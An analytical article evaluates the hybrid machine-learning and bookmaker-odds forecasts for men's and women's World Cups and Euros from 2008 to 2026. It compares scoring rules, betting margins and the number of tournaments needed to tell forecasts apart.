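The match odds were best on every measure. The chosen forest's classification rate was almost as good, with one fewer correct result in 144 matches, but the gap in RPS was clearer. The forest improved on the uninformed forecast's RPS of 0.234 by about two thirds as much as the odds did.

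The paper gives no standard errors. As a rough guide, if two forecasts' win probabilities typically differ by 8 percentage points, the standard error of the gap in RPS over 144 matches is about 0.0055. The forest's deficit of 0.010 would then be just under two standard errors. The difference of 0.003 between the forest and the lasso could easily be due to chance.

The result was more favourable for World Cups. Groll and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 250 matches from 2002 to 2014, first without and then with the team abilities estimated from past results. Both versions included title odds from the German agency ODDSET.

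| Forecast | RPS without these abilities | RPS with them |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Lasso regression | 0.198 | 0.194 |
| Past results alone | – | 0.190 |
| Match odds | – | 0.188 |

With the abilities included, the forest's RPS was 0.001 lower than that of the match odds, and it predicted 139 results correctly, compared with 131 for the odds. The odds had the higher average likelihood, at 42.5% against 41.9%. The RPS difference is much too small to show that the forest was better, so the two seem to have been about equal. Past results alone gave an RPS within 0.002 of that of the match odds, which leaves little room for any combination to improve on the odds.

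The 2018 World Cup provided a stricter test, because the researchers had published their forecast before the tournament. *A hybrid random forest to predict soccer matches in international tournaments* (Groll, Ley and colleagues, 2019) reports that the hybrid forest clearly outperformed all other methods, including the betting odds, on the tournament's 64 matches. This is the best result for the hybrid model so far. However, on the same rough assumption, the standard error of an RPS gap over 64 matches is about 0.008, so one tournament cannot settle whether the hybrid model predicts better than the odds.

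Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024*, extended the Euro test to 195 matches by adding Euro 2020. Their new model averaged the expected goals from the lasso and the forest, weighting the lasso 15% and the forest 85%. It had an RPS of 0.2015 and predicted 96 results correctly. The match odds did better on both measures, with an RPS of 0.1973 and 101 correct predictions.

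The gap in RPS is less than half the gap in the earlier Euro test, but the comparison favours the new model in two ways. The researchers cut the inputs from 21 to eight using a forest trained on all five tournaments, including the ones they later used for testing. They also chose the weights using the same 195 matches.

The number of correctly predicted results is a poor measure, but it decided the choice of weights. Groll and colleagues rescaled each of the three measures from 0 to 100 and picked the weights with the highest average. The forest alone had almost the same RPS and likelihood as the chosen mixture, but it predicted 95 results correctly instead of 96. That one match raised the mixture's rescaled classification score from 50 to 75, enough to give it the highest average.

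Using fewer inputs improved the RPS of most models. For the lasso, it fell from 0.2058 with all 21 inputs to 0.2028 with eight. Part of this gain may arise because the data used to select the inputs included the test matches, but the result is also consistent with the difficulty of learning from so few matches. An extra source of information improves forecasts only if the benefit of including it is greater than the error introduced by estimating its weight.

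### An uneven comparison

Match odds are a difficult benchmark because they use later information than the hybrid model does. Groll and colleagues explain that bookmakers usually set these odds some days before each match, so the odds can reflect injuries and other news from the tournament. The hybrid model uses only information from before the opening match, so its inputs are about a month old by the semifinals.

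A model that equals match odds under these conditions may therefore be better than the odds bookmakers would have quoted before the tournament. These tests do not show how much match odds gain from being set later. The gain may not be enough to make them more accurate, since the FIFA ranking, which also dated from before the tournament, did better than Betfair's odds in 2014.

Other features of the tests favour the model. To predict Euro 2004, it learned from the Euros of 2008 to 2016, which a forecaster in 2004 could not have done. The researchers also chose the methods, and in 2024 the inputs and weights, after seeing how they performed on the test matches, while the bookmakers could not adjust their odds after seeing the results.

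A simple improvement would be to compare the forecasts only on each team's first match, before either side has played. But there were only 36 such matches at the Euros from 2004 to 2016, so the standard error would double. Forecasters could also update the model's inputs before each round and compare its forecasts with odds collected on the same day.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* compared AI forecasts with Polymarket prices recorded at the same time during the 2026 World Cup. The researchers asked AI models for the probable winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches, and collected all forecasts for a round before its first match. They scored every source on the chance it gave the market's favourite of winning. The favourites won 35 of the 44 events. This design would also suit a test of a hybrid model, although 44 events is a very small sample.

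Another test from 2026 does not include odds. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* reports an RPS of about 0.127 on the 2018 and 2022 World Cups for its best models, which use six months of Elo history instead of only the current rating. That is far lower than any score in Groll's tests, but the RPS definitions may differ. For example, dividing the sum in the formula by 3 instead of 2 would turn 0.190 into 0.127. The result suggests that recent changes in Elo ratings help predict matches, but it does not show whether they would add anything to bookmakers' odds.

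### Testing the combination itself

None of these comparisons isolates the value of combining. A match-odds benchmark shows whether the hybrid model is competitive, but it compares different methods with information from different dates. A direct test would score three forecasts on the same matches, all with information from before the tournament:

1. a model that uses only the consensus abilities
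2. the hybrid model without the consensus abilities
3. the full hybrid model

Comparing the third with the first would show what past results, player ratings and the other inputs add to odds, and comparing it with the second would show what odds add to those inputs. The published tests of Groll's hybrid models do not include this comparison. The Euro tests keep the consensus abilities in every model, and the paper on the 2019 Women's World Cup has no test on unseen matches, as it had training data from only two earlier tournaments.

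The closest evidence comes from the World Cup test, which compared models with and without abilities estimated from past results. Both versions included title odds. Adding the abilities reduced the forest's RPS from 0.192 to 0.187 and the lasso's from 0.198 to 0.194, so past results seem to improve a model that already uses odds. But both models used differences in one bookmaker's title probabilities, which are a poor measure of the gap between teams, and past results may have helped mainly by making up for this. The gain could be smaller with proper consensus abilities.

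The lasso that Groll and colleagues fitted for Euro 2024 suggests that this is possible. It gave consensus ability a coefficient of 0.40, so a lead as large as France's over Hungary at Euro 2020 (0.536) raised expected goals by 24%. It set the coefficients of past results and player ratings to zero but kept market value, GDP, the number of Champions League players and, with a tiny coefficient, the FIFA rank.

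On these data, past results and player ratings added nothing useful to the lasso once it included the odds, though some other inputs helped. This does not prove that results and ratings are worthless, because when several inputs contain nearly the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a slightly different set of matches might change the selection. The forest ranked the odds and market value highest but used all eight inputs.

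More direct tests from league football have had mixed results. Adding odds improved Forrest and colleagues' model of English football, but Egidi and colleagues' combined model did slightly worse than odds alone.

Even the direct test might not give a clear answer. If the full model and the odds-only model typically differ by 5 percentage points in their win probabilities, the difference in RPS between them over the 535 matches used to train the 2026 model would have a standard error of about 0.002. An improvement of that size would be too small to detect reliably without about 1,700 matches in total, which would take another thirty years of World Cups and Euros. A larger improvement, such as 0.005, should already be detectable.

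### Can the forecasts make money?

Forecasting more accurately than the odds is not enough to make a profit, because the bettor also has to overcome the bookmaker's margin. The typical margin on title odds for men's tournaments has been about 15 to 17%. For Euro 2024, Groll and colleagues put it at 16.8% across 28 bookmakers.

The table uses the δ model to show how large a team's real chance has to be for a bet to break even.

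| Implied probability | Odds with 15% margin | Chance needed | Odds with 17% margin | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.40 | 22.7% | 4.32 | 23.1% |
| 10% | 8.65 | 11.6% | 8.47 | 11.8% |
| 1% | 85.2 | 1.17% | 83.2 | 1.20% |

For a bet to be justified, the true value of p/(1 − p) must be 18% higher than the bookmaker's if the margin is 15%, and 20% higher if it is 17%. A forecast based only on the bookmaker consensus cannot justify a bet at typical odds, because it reproduces the bookmakers' own probabilities.

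A hybrid model's title probabilities can differ enough from the bookmakers' for a bet to look profitable. For Euro 2024, the hybrid model gave France a 19.2% chance of the title, compared with 17.6% in the bookmaker consensus, but this difference was too small to cover a typical bookmaker's margin. Spain, the eventual champion, was very close to the break-even point, at 11.4% against 9.7%. Only bets on the Netherlands (7.6% against 4.8%) and Switzerland (1.6% against 1.2%) looked profitable.

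The Netherlands illustrates the risk. Several bookmakers quoted odds of 17.00, at which the model's probability implies an expected profit of 29%. But the model's match probabilities were less accurate than the odds in the Euro tests, so a large disagreement is at least as likely to come from an error in the model as from one in the odds. Groll and colleagues suggest a possible cause. Their model gave the twelve weakest teams a combined chance of only 3%, compared with 7.4% in the consensus, which left more for the others. If the model underrated those twelve teams, part of the 29% came from that error.

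Shopping around can reduce the margin. Most bookmakers quoted between 4.00 and 4.50 on England before Euro 2024, but Betfred quoted 5.00. At the consensus probability of 20.5%, that bet had an expected profit of 2.5%, even without a model. That profit depends on finding an unusually high price and on the consensus being right. Bookmakers can also restrict customers who win consistently. Exchanges and prediction markets have smaller margins, so a forecaster needs less of an advantage there.

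It is also very hard to show that a title-betting strategy works. Suppose a bettor has a real 10% advantage at odds of 8.65, so each €1 bet returns €1.10 on average. These bets lose about seven times out of eight, and the results vary so much that the bettor would need about 3,300 independent bets for the average profit to reach two standard errors above zero.

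## How the forecasts did, tournament by tournament, 2008 to 2026

Zeileis, Groll and their co-workers have forecast every men's World Cup and Euro since 2008 and every women's World Cup and Euro since 2019, 14 tournaments in all. The table shows each forecast's favourite and the probability it gave the eventual winner.

The log score is the log-loss, −ln(p), where p is the forecast title probability of the team that won. Lower scores are better. The last column shows the score of a forecast that gives every team the same chance.

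| Tournament | Teams | Forecast | Favourite | Winner | Winner's rank | Log score | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 2008 | 16 | Consensus | Germany 17.6% | Spain 12.3% | 2nd | 2.10 | 2.77 |
| World Cup 2010 | 32 | Consensus | Spain 17.9% | Spain 17.9% | 1st | 1.72 | 3.47 |
| Euro 2012 | 16 | Consensus | Spain 25.8% | Spain 25.8% | 1st | 1.35 | 2.77 |
| World Cup 2014 | 32 | Consensus | Brazil 22.5% | Germany 13.4% | 3rd | 2.01 | 3.47 |
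| Euro 2016 | 24 | Consensus | France 21.5% | Portugal 4.1% | 7th | 3.19 | 3.18 |
| World Cup 2018 | 32 | Consensus | Brazil 16.6% | France 12.1% | 4th | 2.11 | 3.47 |
| Women's World Cup 2019 | 24 | Hybrid | USA 28.1% | USA 28.1% | 1st | 1.27 | 3.18 |
| Euro 2020 | 24 | Hybrid | France 14.8% | Italy 7.9% | 5th or lower | 2.54 | 3.18 |
| Women's Euro 2022 | 16 | Consensus | Spain 19.6% | England 16.6% | 2nd | 1.80 | 2.77 |
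| World Cup 2022 | 32 | Hybrid | Brazil 15.0% | Argentina 11.2% | 2nd | 2.19 | 3.47 |
| Women's World Cup 2023 | 32 | Consensus | USA 21.5% | Spain 13.1% | 3rd | 2.03 | 3.47 |
| Euro 2024 | 24 | Hybrid | France 19.2% | Spain 11.4% | 4th | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| Women's Euro 2025 | 16 | Hybrid | Spain 27.2% | England 17.2% | 4th | 1.76 | 2.77 |
| World Cup 2026 | 48 | Hybrid | Spain 14.5% | Spain 14.5% | 1st | 1.93 | 3.87 |
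| Average | – | – | – | – | – | 2.01 | 3.21 |

The Euro 2008 figures come from the model that Leitner and colleagues published in October 2008, after the tournament, not from their May forecast. For 2018 the table uses the consensus, although Groll and colleagues also published their first hybrid forecast that year. The women's forecasts for 2022 and 2023 use only odds because the forecasters ran out of time at the end of a busy academic year, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Probabilistic forecasting for the UEFA Women's Euro 2022* and *Probabilistic forecasting for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2023*.

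### How often the favourites won

The favourite won four of the 14 tournaments. The favourites' probabilities add up to 2.8, which is the expected number of wins if those probabilities were exactly right. The chance of four or more wins would then be about 30%, so the record is not evidence that the forecasts were too confident or too cautious about their favourites.

Fourteen tournaments could hardly reveal a small bias in the favourites' probabilities. The favourites won four, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 58% for their true success rate. Raising every favourite's probability by one percentage point, roughly the correction that the favourite-longshot bias might call for, would change the expected number of wins from 2.8 to 3.0.

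The count also depends on luck, because four of the finals the favourite played in went to extra time. Spain won in 2010 and again in 2026, when Ferran Torres scored against Argentina in the 106th minute, as AsiaOne's *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026) reports. France lost to Portugal in 2016, and Spain's women lost to England in 2025 on penalties, according to UEFA, European football's governing body. With the same forecasts, the favourites could have won anywhere from two to six titles, depending on the results of those four matches.

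According to the University of Innsbruck, Groll is less interested in the winner than in whether the teams forecast to go far do so. A simple version of this check is to count how often one of the four highest-rated teams won the title. They won 12 of the 14 tournaments, compared with about 8.4 expected from their combined probabilities. If the forecasts were exactly right, 12 or more wins would occur about 4% of the time.

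This suggests that the forecasts gave the leading teams too low a chance of winning and the rest too high a chance. Taking too little of the bookmakers' margin out of the outsiders' odds would cause the same error, although six of the 14 forecasts also used other information. But the result depends on how many teams count as leading, since three of the winners ranked fourth. Counting only the top three gives nine winners against an expected 6.8, which is not an unusual difference.

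### Scoring the winner's probability

Counting how often the favourite won treats a 14.5% forecast for Spain the same as a 50% forecast. The log score uses the probability given to the eventual winner and, unlike the average likelihood, is a proper scoring rule.

The forecasts' average log score over the 14 tournaments was 2.01, equivalent to giving the winner a 13.4% chance every time. Giving every team an equal chance would have scored 3.21, equivalent to 4.0%, so the forecasts typically gave the winner 3.3 times as high a chance. The average improvement of 1.20 has a standard error of about 0.14, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck.

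Only one forecast gave the eventual winner less than an equal chance. In 2016, Zeileis and colleagues gave Portugal 4.1%, slightly less than 1 in 24. This doesn't make it a bad forecast, because any forecast that favours some teams must give others less than an equal chance, and sometimes one of those teams wins.

Equal chances are an easy benchmark to beat, because some teams, such as Spain, are clearly more likely to win the World Cup than others, such as Curaçao. It gets easier as a tournament admits more weak teams. The 2026 forecast has the largest gain in the table, 1.94, because it gave the winner 14.5%, about seven times the equal share of 1 in 48. The Euro 2012 forecast gave the winner 25.8%, but its gain was only 1.42, because with 16 teams this was about four times the equal share.

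A better benchmark is a forecast's expected score if its own probabilities are right. This is the average of −log(p) over all the teams, weighted by p, each team's probability of winning. For the title probabilities that Groll and colleagues published for Euro 2024, this average is about 2.33. Spain's win scored 2.17, so it was slightly less surprising than the average outcome under those probabilities.

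The log score is infinite if a forecast gives a team no chance and that team wins. The Euro 2024 forecast shows 0.0% for both Georgia and Albania after 100,000 simulations. If these are scored as zero, a win by either team would have made the average score infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Forecasters who expect to be scored this way should run more simulations or set a small minimum probability.

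### Grading the whole finishing order

The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the champion. If England had beaten Spain in the Euro 2024 final, the score would have changed, but the forecast's success in picking the other semifinalists would not have affected it in either case.

Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions*, propose a score that covers every team's progress. They point out that people would call a forecast a failure if its favourite, with a 13.5% chance, went out in the first round, even though the same forecast gave an 86.5% chance that the team would not win. Their tournament rank probability score (TRPS) extends the score for single matches. For each team and each stage, it compares the forecast probability x of getting at least that far with the outcome o, which is 1 if the team did so and 0 if not:

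TRPS = average of (o − x)² over all teams and stages

A perfect forecast scores 0. The final stage, being eliminated in the groups or better, is left out because every team achieves it.

England's results at Euro 2024 show how it works. England reached the final and lost.

| Stage reached | Hybrid forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round of 16 | 97.0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Quarterfinal | 72.2% | 1 | 0.077 |
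| Semifinal | 47.8% | 1 | 0.272 |
| Final | 28.8% | 1 | 0.507 |
| Title | 16.7% | 0 | 0.028 |

The mean of the five errors is 0.177. Repeating the calculation for all 24 teams and averaging gives a TRPS of 0.095. A forecast that gave every team equal chances would have scored 0.140. If the hybrid's probabilities were exactly right, its expected score would be 0.112, so the tournament followed the forecast more closely than expected. All four semifinalists (Spain, England, France and the Netherlands) were among the model's top six.

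At Euro 2024, the forecast probabilities of getting out of the group were also close to what happened. Eight teams had a chance above 80%, and all of them went through, compared with an expected 7.4. Of the five teams between 70 and 80%, three went through, compared with an expected 3.7. Of the ten teams between 30 and 66%, five went through, compared with an expected 4.7. Albania, at 18.3%, went out. Zeileis, in *Evaluation of the UEFA Euro 2024 group stage forecast*, calls Austria the biggest surprise because it finished first in a group with France and the Netherlands. The article also reports 14 draws in 36 matches, somewhat more than the model predicted.

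The TRPS gives credit for being nearly right. Ekstrøm and colleagues illustrate this with four teams in three categories (winner, runner-up and the other two). One forecaster is certain that team 1 will win and team 2 will come second. Another favours the same order but gives team 1 only a 70% chance of the title. If that order is correct, the certain forecaster scores 0 and the other 0.063. If team 2 wins and team 1 comes second, they score 0.250 and 0.213. Giving every team equal chances scores 0.219, which is better than the certain forecaster's score when the order is reversed.

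This matters because public discussion often treats forecasts as a predicted finishing order. Ekstrøm and colleagues simulated knockout tournaments with 32 fairly evenly matched teams. A forecaster who knew the true order of strength and predicted with certainty that the teams would finish in that order scored 0.165 on average, where lower is better. Giving every team equal chances scored 0.13 on average, and using the true probabilities scored 0.089.

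They then scored five forecasts for the 2018 World Cup:

| Forecast | TRPS | Weighted log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Based on one Danish bookmaker's odds | 0.086 | 0.367 |
| Hybrid random forest | 0.089 | 0.365 |
| Hybrid with later changes | 0.090 | 0.371 |
| Elo ratings | 0.101 | 0.421 |
| Equal chances | 0.120 | 0.455 |

The odds-based forecast had the best TRPS, and the original hybrid had the best log loss. The odds-based forecast had put more probability on Germany, Brazil and Spain, which all did worse than expected, and log loss penalized this more heavily than TRPS did. Both scoring rules are reasonable but give different orders, so the forecasts are too close to rank.

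The gap to the Elo forecast is larger. Ekstrøm and colleagues suggest that Elo ratings may adjust too slowly to reflect how good a team is at the start of a tournament, while bookmakers can react immediately. The two models also differed in how they predicted results from team strengths, so the odds may not explain the whole gap.

Averaging the two best forecasts gave a TRPS of 0.085, slightly better than either alone. This is weak evidence for combining forecasts, and Ekstrøm and colleagues chose the two after seeing their scores.

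### "Correctly predicted the final"

The forecasters and their universities have often described the record by listing their correct predictions. Zeileis, Leitner and Hornik write in *History Repeating* (2012) that their method "correctly predicted the EURO 2008 final" and Spain's win at the 2010 World Cup. By 2014 the list also included Spain's title at Euro 2012.

The 2010 and 2012 claims are accurate if "predicted" means that the favourite won. But other methods also rated Spain highly in 2010. Topend Sports' *2010 World Cup Predictions* lists Spain first by Elo rating and second in the FIFA ranking. By contrast, a Goldman Sachs model gave Brazil 26.6% and Spain 15%, though the bank calculated these 2010 probabilities only in 2014.

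Leitner and colleagues put the probability of a Euro 2008 final between Germany and Spain at 20.2% in October 2008 and at about 20.5% in their 2010 paper, both after the final had taken place. These figures are hard to reconcile with the two teams' title probabilities, which add up to 29.9%. If Germany and Spain met in the final 20.2% of the time, one of them would win the title in all of those cases, which leaves only 9.7 percentage points for either team to win the title against another opponent.

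The bracket kept the two teams in opposite halves. To meet in the final that often, each would have needed about a 45% chance of reaching it, and there would have been about a 50% chance that exactly one of them did. To match their title probabilities, the two favourites would then have had to lose four out of five finals against other teams. If each instead won half of the finals it reached, the title probabilities would imply about a 9% chance that they would meet in the final.

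A probability of 9% would be in line with later tournaments. The most likely final had a chance of 8.9% in 2012 (Spain against Germany), 6.5% in 2014 (Brazil against Argentina), 5.7% in 2016 and 5.5% in 2018. For Euro 2024, it was England against Germany at 5.4%, according to Zeileis in *Forecasting the UEFA Euro 2024 with a machine learning ensemble*. None of these five finals took place, which was the most likely outcome under the forecasts because the five probabilities add up to only 0.32.

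Some titles and headlines presented these small chances as plain predictions. The full title of the 2012 paper says that Spain beats Germany in the final. The paper gave that final a probability of 8.9% and Spain a 52.9% chance of winning it, so the predicted result had a probability of 4.7%. Spain did win the tournament, but beat Italy in the final. The 2014 title predicted a home victory for Brazil, which had a 22.5% chance and lost its semifinal 7–1 to Germany. In 2021 a University of Innsbruck article had the headline that France "will be European champion", based on a 14.8% chance. France went out in the round of 16.

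WU Vienna's *Spain to win EURO 2012* wrongly credits the statisticians with predicting the winner of Euro 2008. Their favourite was Germany, the losing finalist.

The University of Innsbruck names two more successes. The first is that the consensus picked three of the four semifinalists in 2014, which is a good result. For comparison, the expected number of semifinalists among the four highest-rated teams at Euro 2024 was 1.8, and the actual number was three. The second is that the model predicted France's win over Germany in the Euro 2016 semifinal. The model had given France a 50.5% chance in that match, so this prediction deserves about as much credit as a correct guess on a coin toss. In the final, France had a 68.8% chance against Portugal and lost.

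A model that used no bookmaker odds had an even better record. DIW Berlin's *EURO 2012* (2012) describes a model that picks the team with the most valuable squad. It had named the winners in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and it correctly chose Spain for 2012. If a first choice wins 20% of the time, the chance of four in a row is 1 in 625. However, the four successes were not independent, because three of them were wins by the same Spanish team near its peak. Many people also publish forecasts for every tournament, and it is those with a winning streak who write about it.

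### Hybrid forecasts against the odds

The consensus forecasts in the first table have an average log score of 2.04 and the hybrid forecasts 1.98. The two averages cover different tournaments, so the difference between them partly reflects which teams happened to win. A fair comparison needs both types of forecast for the same tournament.

| Tournament | Winner | Hybrid | Odds only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
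| Women's World Cup 2019 | USA | 28.1% | 18.1% | 1.55 |
| Euro 2020 | Italy | 7.9% | 7.5% | 1.05 |
| Euro 2024 | Spain | 11.4% | 9.7% | 1.18 |
| World Cup 2026 | Spain | 14.5% | 15.0% | 0.97 |

The 2026 figure comes from FanDuel's odds alone, with the margin removed by the δ model, while the others are consensus probabilities. Multiplying the four ratios gives 1.86, so these winners were nearly twice as likely under the hybrid forecasts as under the odds. Someone who initially thought each was equally likely to be the better forecaster would now give the hybrid about a 65% chance. This is mild evidence for combining odds with statistical models, and the table leaves out 2018, when the two types of forecast scored about the same on the TRPS and log loss.

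Most of the advantage comes from the 2019 Women's World Cup. The bookmakers' odds gave France, the host, an 18.7% chance of winning and the United States 18.1%. The hybrid model gave France 14.3% and the United States 28.1%. The University of Innsbruck's *Hybrid machine learning forecasts for the 2019 FIFA Women's World Cup* attributes the difference to home advantage. The bookmakers expected it to help France a great deal, but it was unimportant in the random forest because the hosts of the two training tournaments, Germany in 2011 and Canada in 2015, had both lost in the quarterfinals.

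Two hosts' disappointing results are very little evidence about home advantage. Germany was the clear favourite in 2011, with a bookmaker probability of almost 40%, and lost to Japan in extra time. If Germany had won that match, the forest might have given home advantage more weight, raising France's chances and lowering those of the United States. The hybrid's best result was therefore partly due to a pattern learned from too few cases.

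At Euro 2024 the bookmaker consensus favoured England, while the hybrid model favoured France. England reached the final and France lost in the semifinals, which favours the consensus, but Spain's title favours the hybrid. The Netherlands, which the hybrid rated more highly than the consensus did, also reached the semifinals. The differences between the two forecasts were small, and a single tournament can provide examples in favour of either.

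The Women's Euro 2025 probably also counts in the hybrid's favour. Most bookmakers clearly favoured Spain over Germany, France and England, while the hybrid rated the four teams almost equally strong (R-bloggers, 2025). It gave Spain a 27.2% chance of the title, mainly because of an easier draw. England had a much harder group but beat Spain on penalties in the final. The hybrid had given England a 17.2% chance of the title, compared with 14% in a separate simulation by the University of Portsmouth (2025).

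### The 2026 World Cup

The 2026 hybrid model ranked Germany fourth, whereas the bookmakers had it seventh. It also ranked Argentina and Brazil lower than the bookmakers typically did, as Zeileis pointed out before the tournament.

The next table compares the hybrid with FanDuel's odds, again under the δ model, and with prices on the prediction market Kalshi. The last column shows how much more likely each team was to win the title under the hybrid than under FanDuel's odds.

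| Team | Hybrid | FanDuel | Kalshi | Hybrid / FanDuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 14.5% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 0.97 |
| France | 12.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% | 0.86 |
| England | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 1.14 |
| Portugal | 8.9% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 1.10 |
| Argentina | 8.2% | 7.7% | 9.1% | 1.06 |
| Brazil | 4.7% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 0.55 |

Brazil was the only team in the table on which the forecasts differed sharply, and a Brazilian title would have counted heavily against the hybrid. The hybrid would have gained support if Germany had won, because it gave Germany 11.2%, while FanDuel's odds ranked Germany seventh, with a lower probability than Argentina's 7.7%. The hybrid gave Argentina a lower chance than Kalshi did, but a slightly higher one than FanDuel did.

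The final was between Spain and Argentina, and everyone had roughly agreed on both teams' chances. PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026) notes that the result ended Argentina's reign as world champion, and The Jerusalem Post's *Spain beats Argentina 1-0 in World Cup final* describes Spain as the reigning European champions. If Argentina had scored the extra-time goal instead, the comparison with FanDuel would have been 1.06 rather than 0.97. Either figure would be little evidence of whether the hybrid improved on the odds.

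Spain won, and all the main forecasts had it as the favourite or close to it, including Opta's, which gave it a 16.1% chance. The log scores are 1.93 for the hybrid, 1.90 for FanDuel under the δ model, 1.83 for Opta and 1.79 for Kalshi's raw price. The hybrid comes last only because it gave Spain a slightly lower chance than the others did.

The method for removing the margin mattered as much as the choice of forecaster. FanDuel's odds would have scored 1.84 with the power method, an improvement of 0.06 on the δ model. That is larger than the gap between the hybrid and FanDuel.

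The hybrid forecast differed from the bookmakers' mainly on Germany and Brazil, and neither team reached the final. Scoring a title forecast doesn't take into account how far the losing teams went. Testing these differences would require scoring the two teams' probabilities of reaching each round, as the TRPS does, or the probabilities for their individual matches. Even then, two teams play too few matches in one tournament to show which forecast was better.

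### How many tournaments would it take?

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) helps to explain why similar forecasts are so hard to tell apart. The paper considers contests in which people state probabilities for events and receive a score equal to the squared error. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

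The first part is pure chance and is the same for all contestants. The second part depends on the forecaster's skill and is tiny for good forecasters.

Before Euro 2024, for example, the hybrid gave England a 16.7% chance of the title and the consensus gave it 20.5%. If the hybrid was exactly right, its expected squared error was 0.167 × 0.833, or 0.139, all of it due to chance. The consensus's expected error was higher by 0.038², or 0.0014, which is about one hundredth of that. This difference is too small for one tournament to show which forecast is better.

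The log score leads to the same conclusion for the title as a whole. If the hybrid's probabilities for all 24 teams at Euro 2024 were exactly right, its log score would be better than that of the consensus by about 0.032 on average. The difference in a single tournament would vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.23, depending on who won. The number of tournaments needed for the average difference to reach two standard errors is

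(2 × 0.23 / 0.032)² ≈ 200

A men's World Cup or Euros takes place every two years, so this would take about four centuries. Including the women's tournaments would halve the wait. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one of the two forecasts is perfect. If both are slightly wrong, the difference in quality is probably smaller and takes longer to detect.

If two forecasts differed twice as much as these did, it would take about 50 tournaments to tell them apart, a quarter as many as here. The 14 tournaments so far are enough to show that the forecasts are far better than equal chances, because that difference averages 1.20 per tournament instead of 0.032. They would probably also have been enough to detect a forecaster who regularly gave the eventual champions only half the probability that the bookmakers did.
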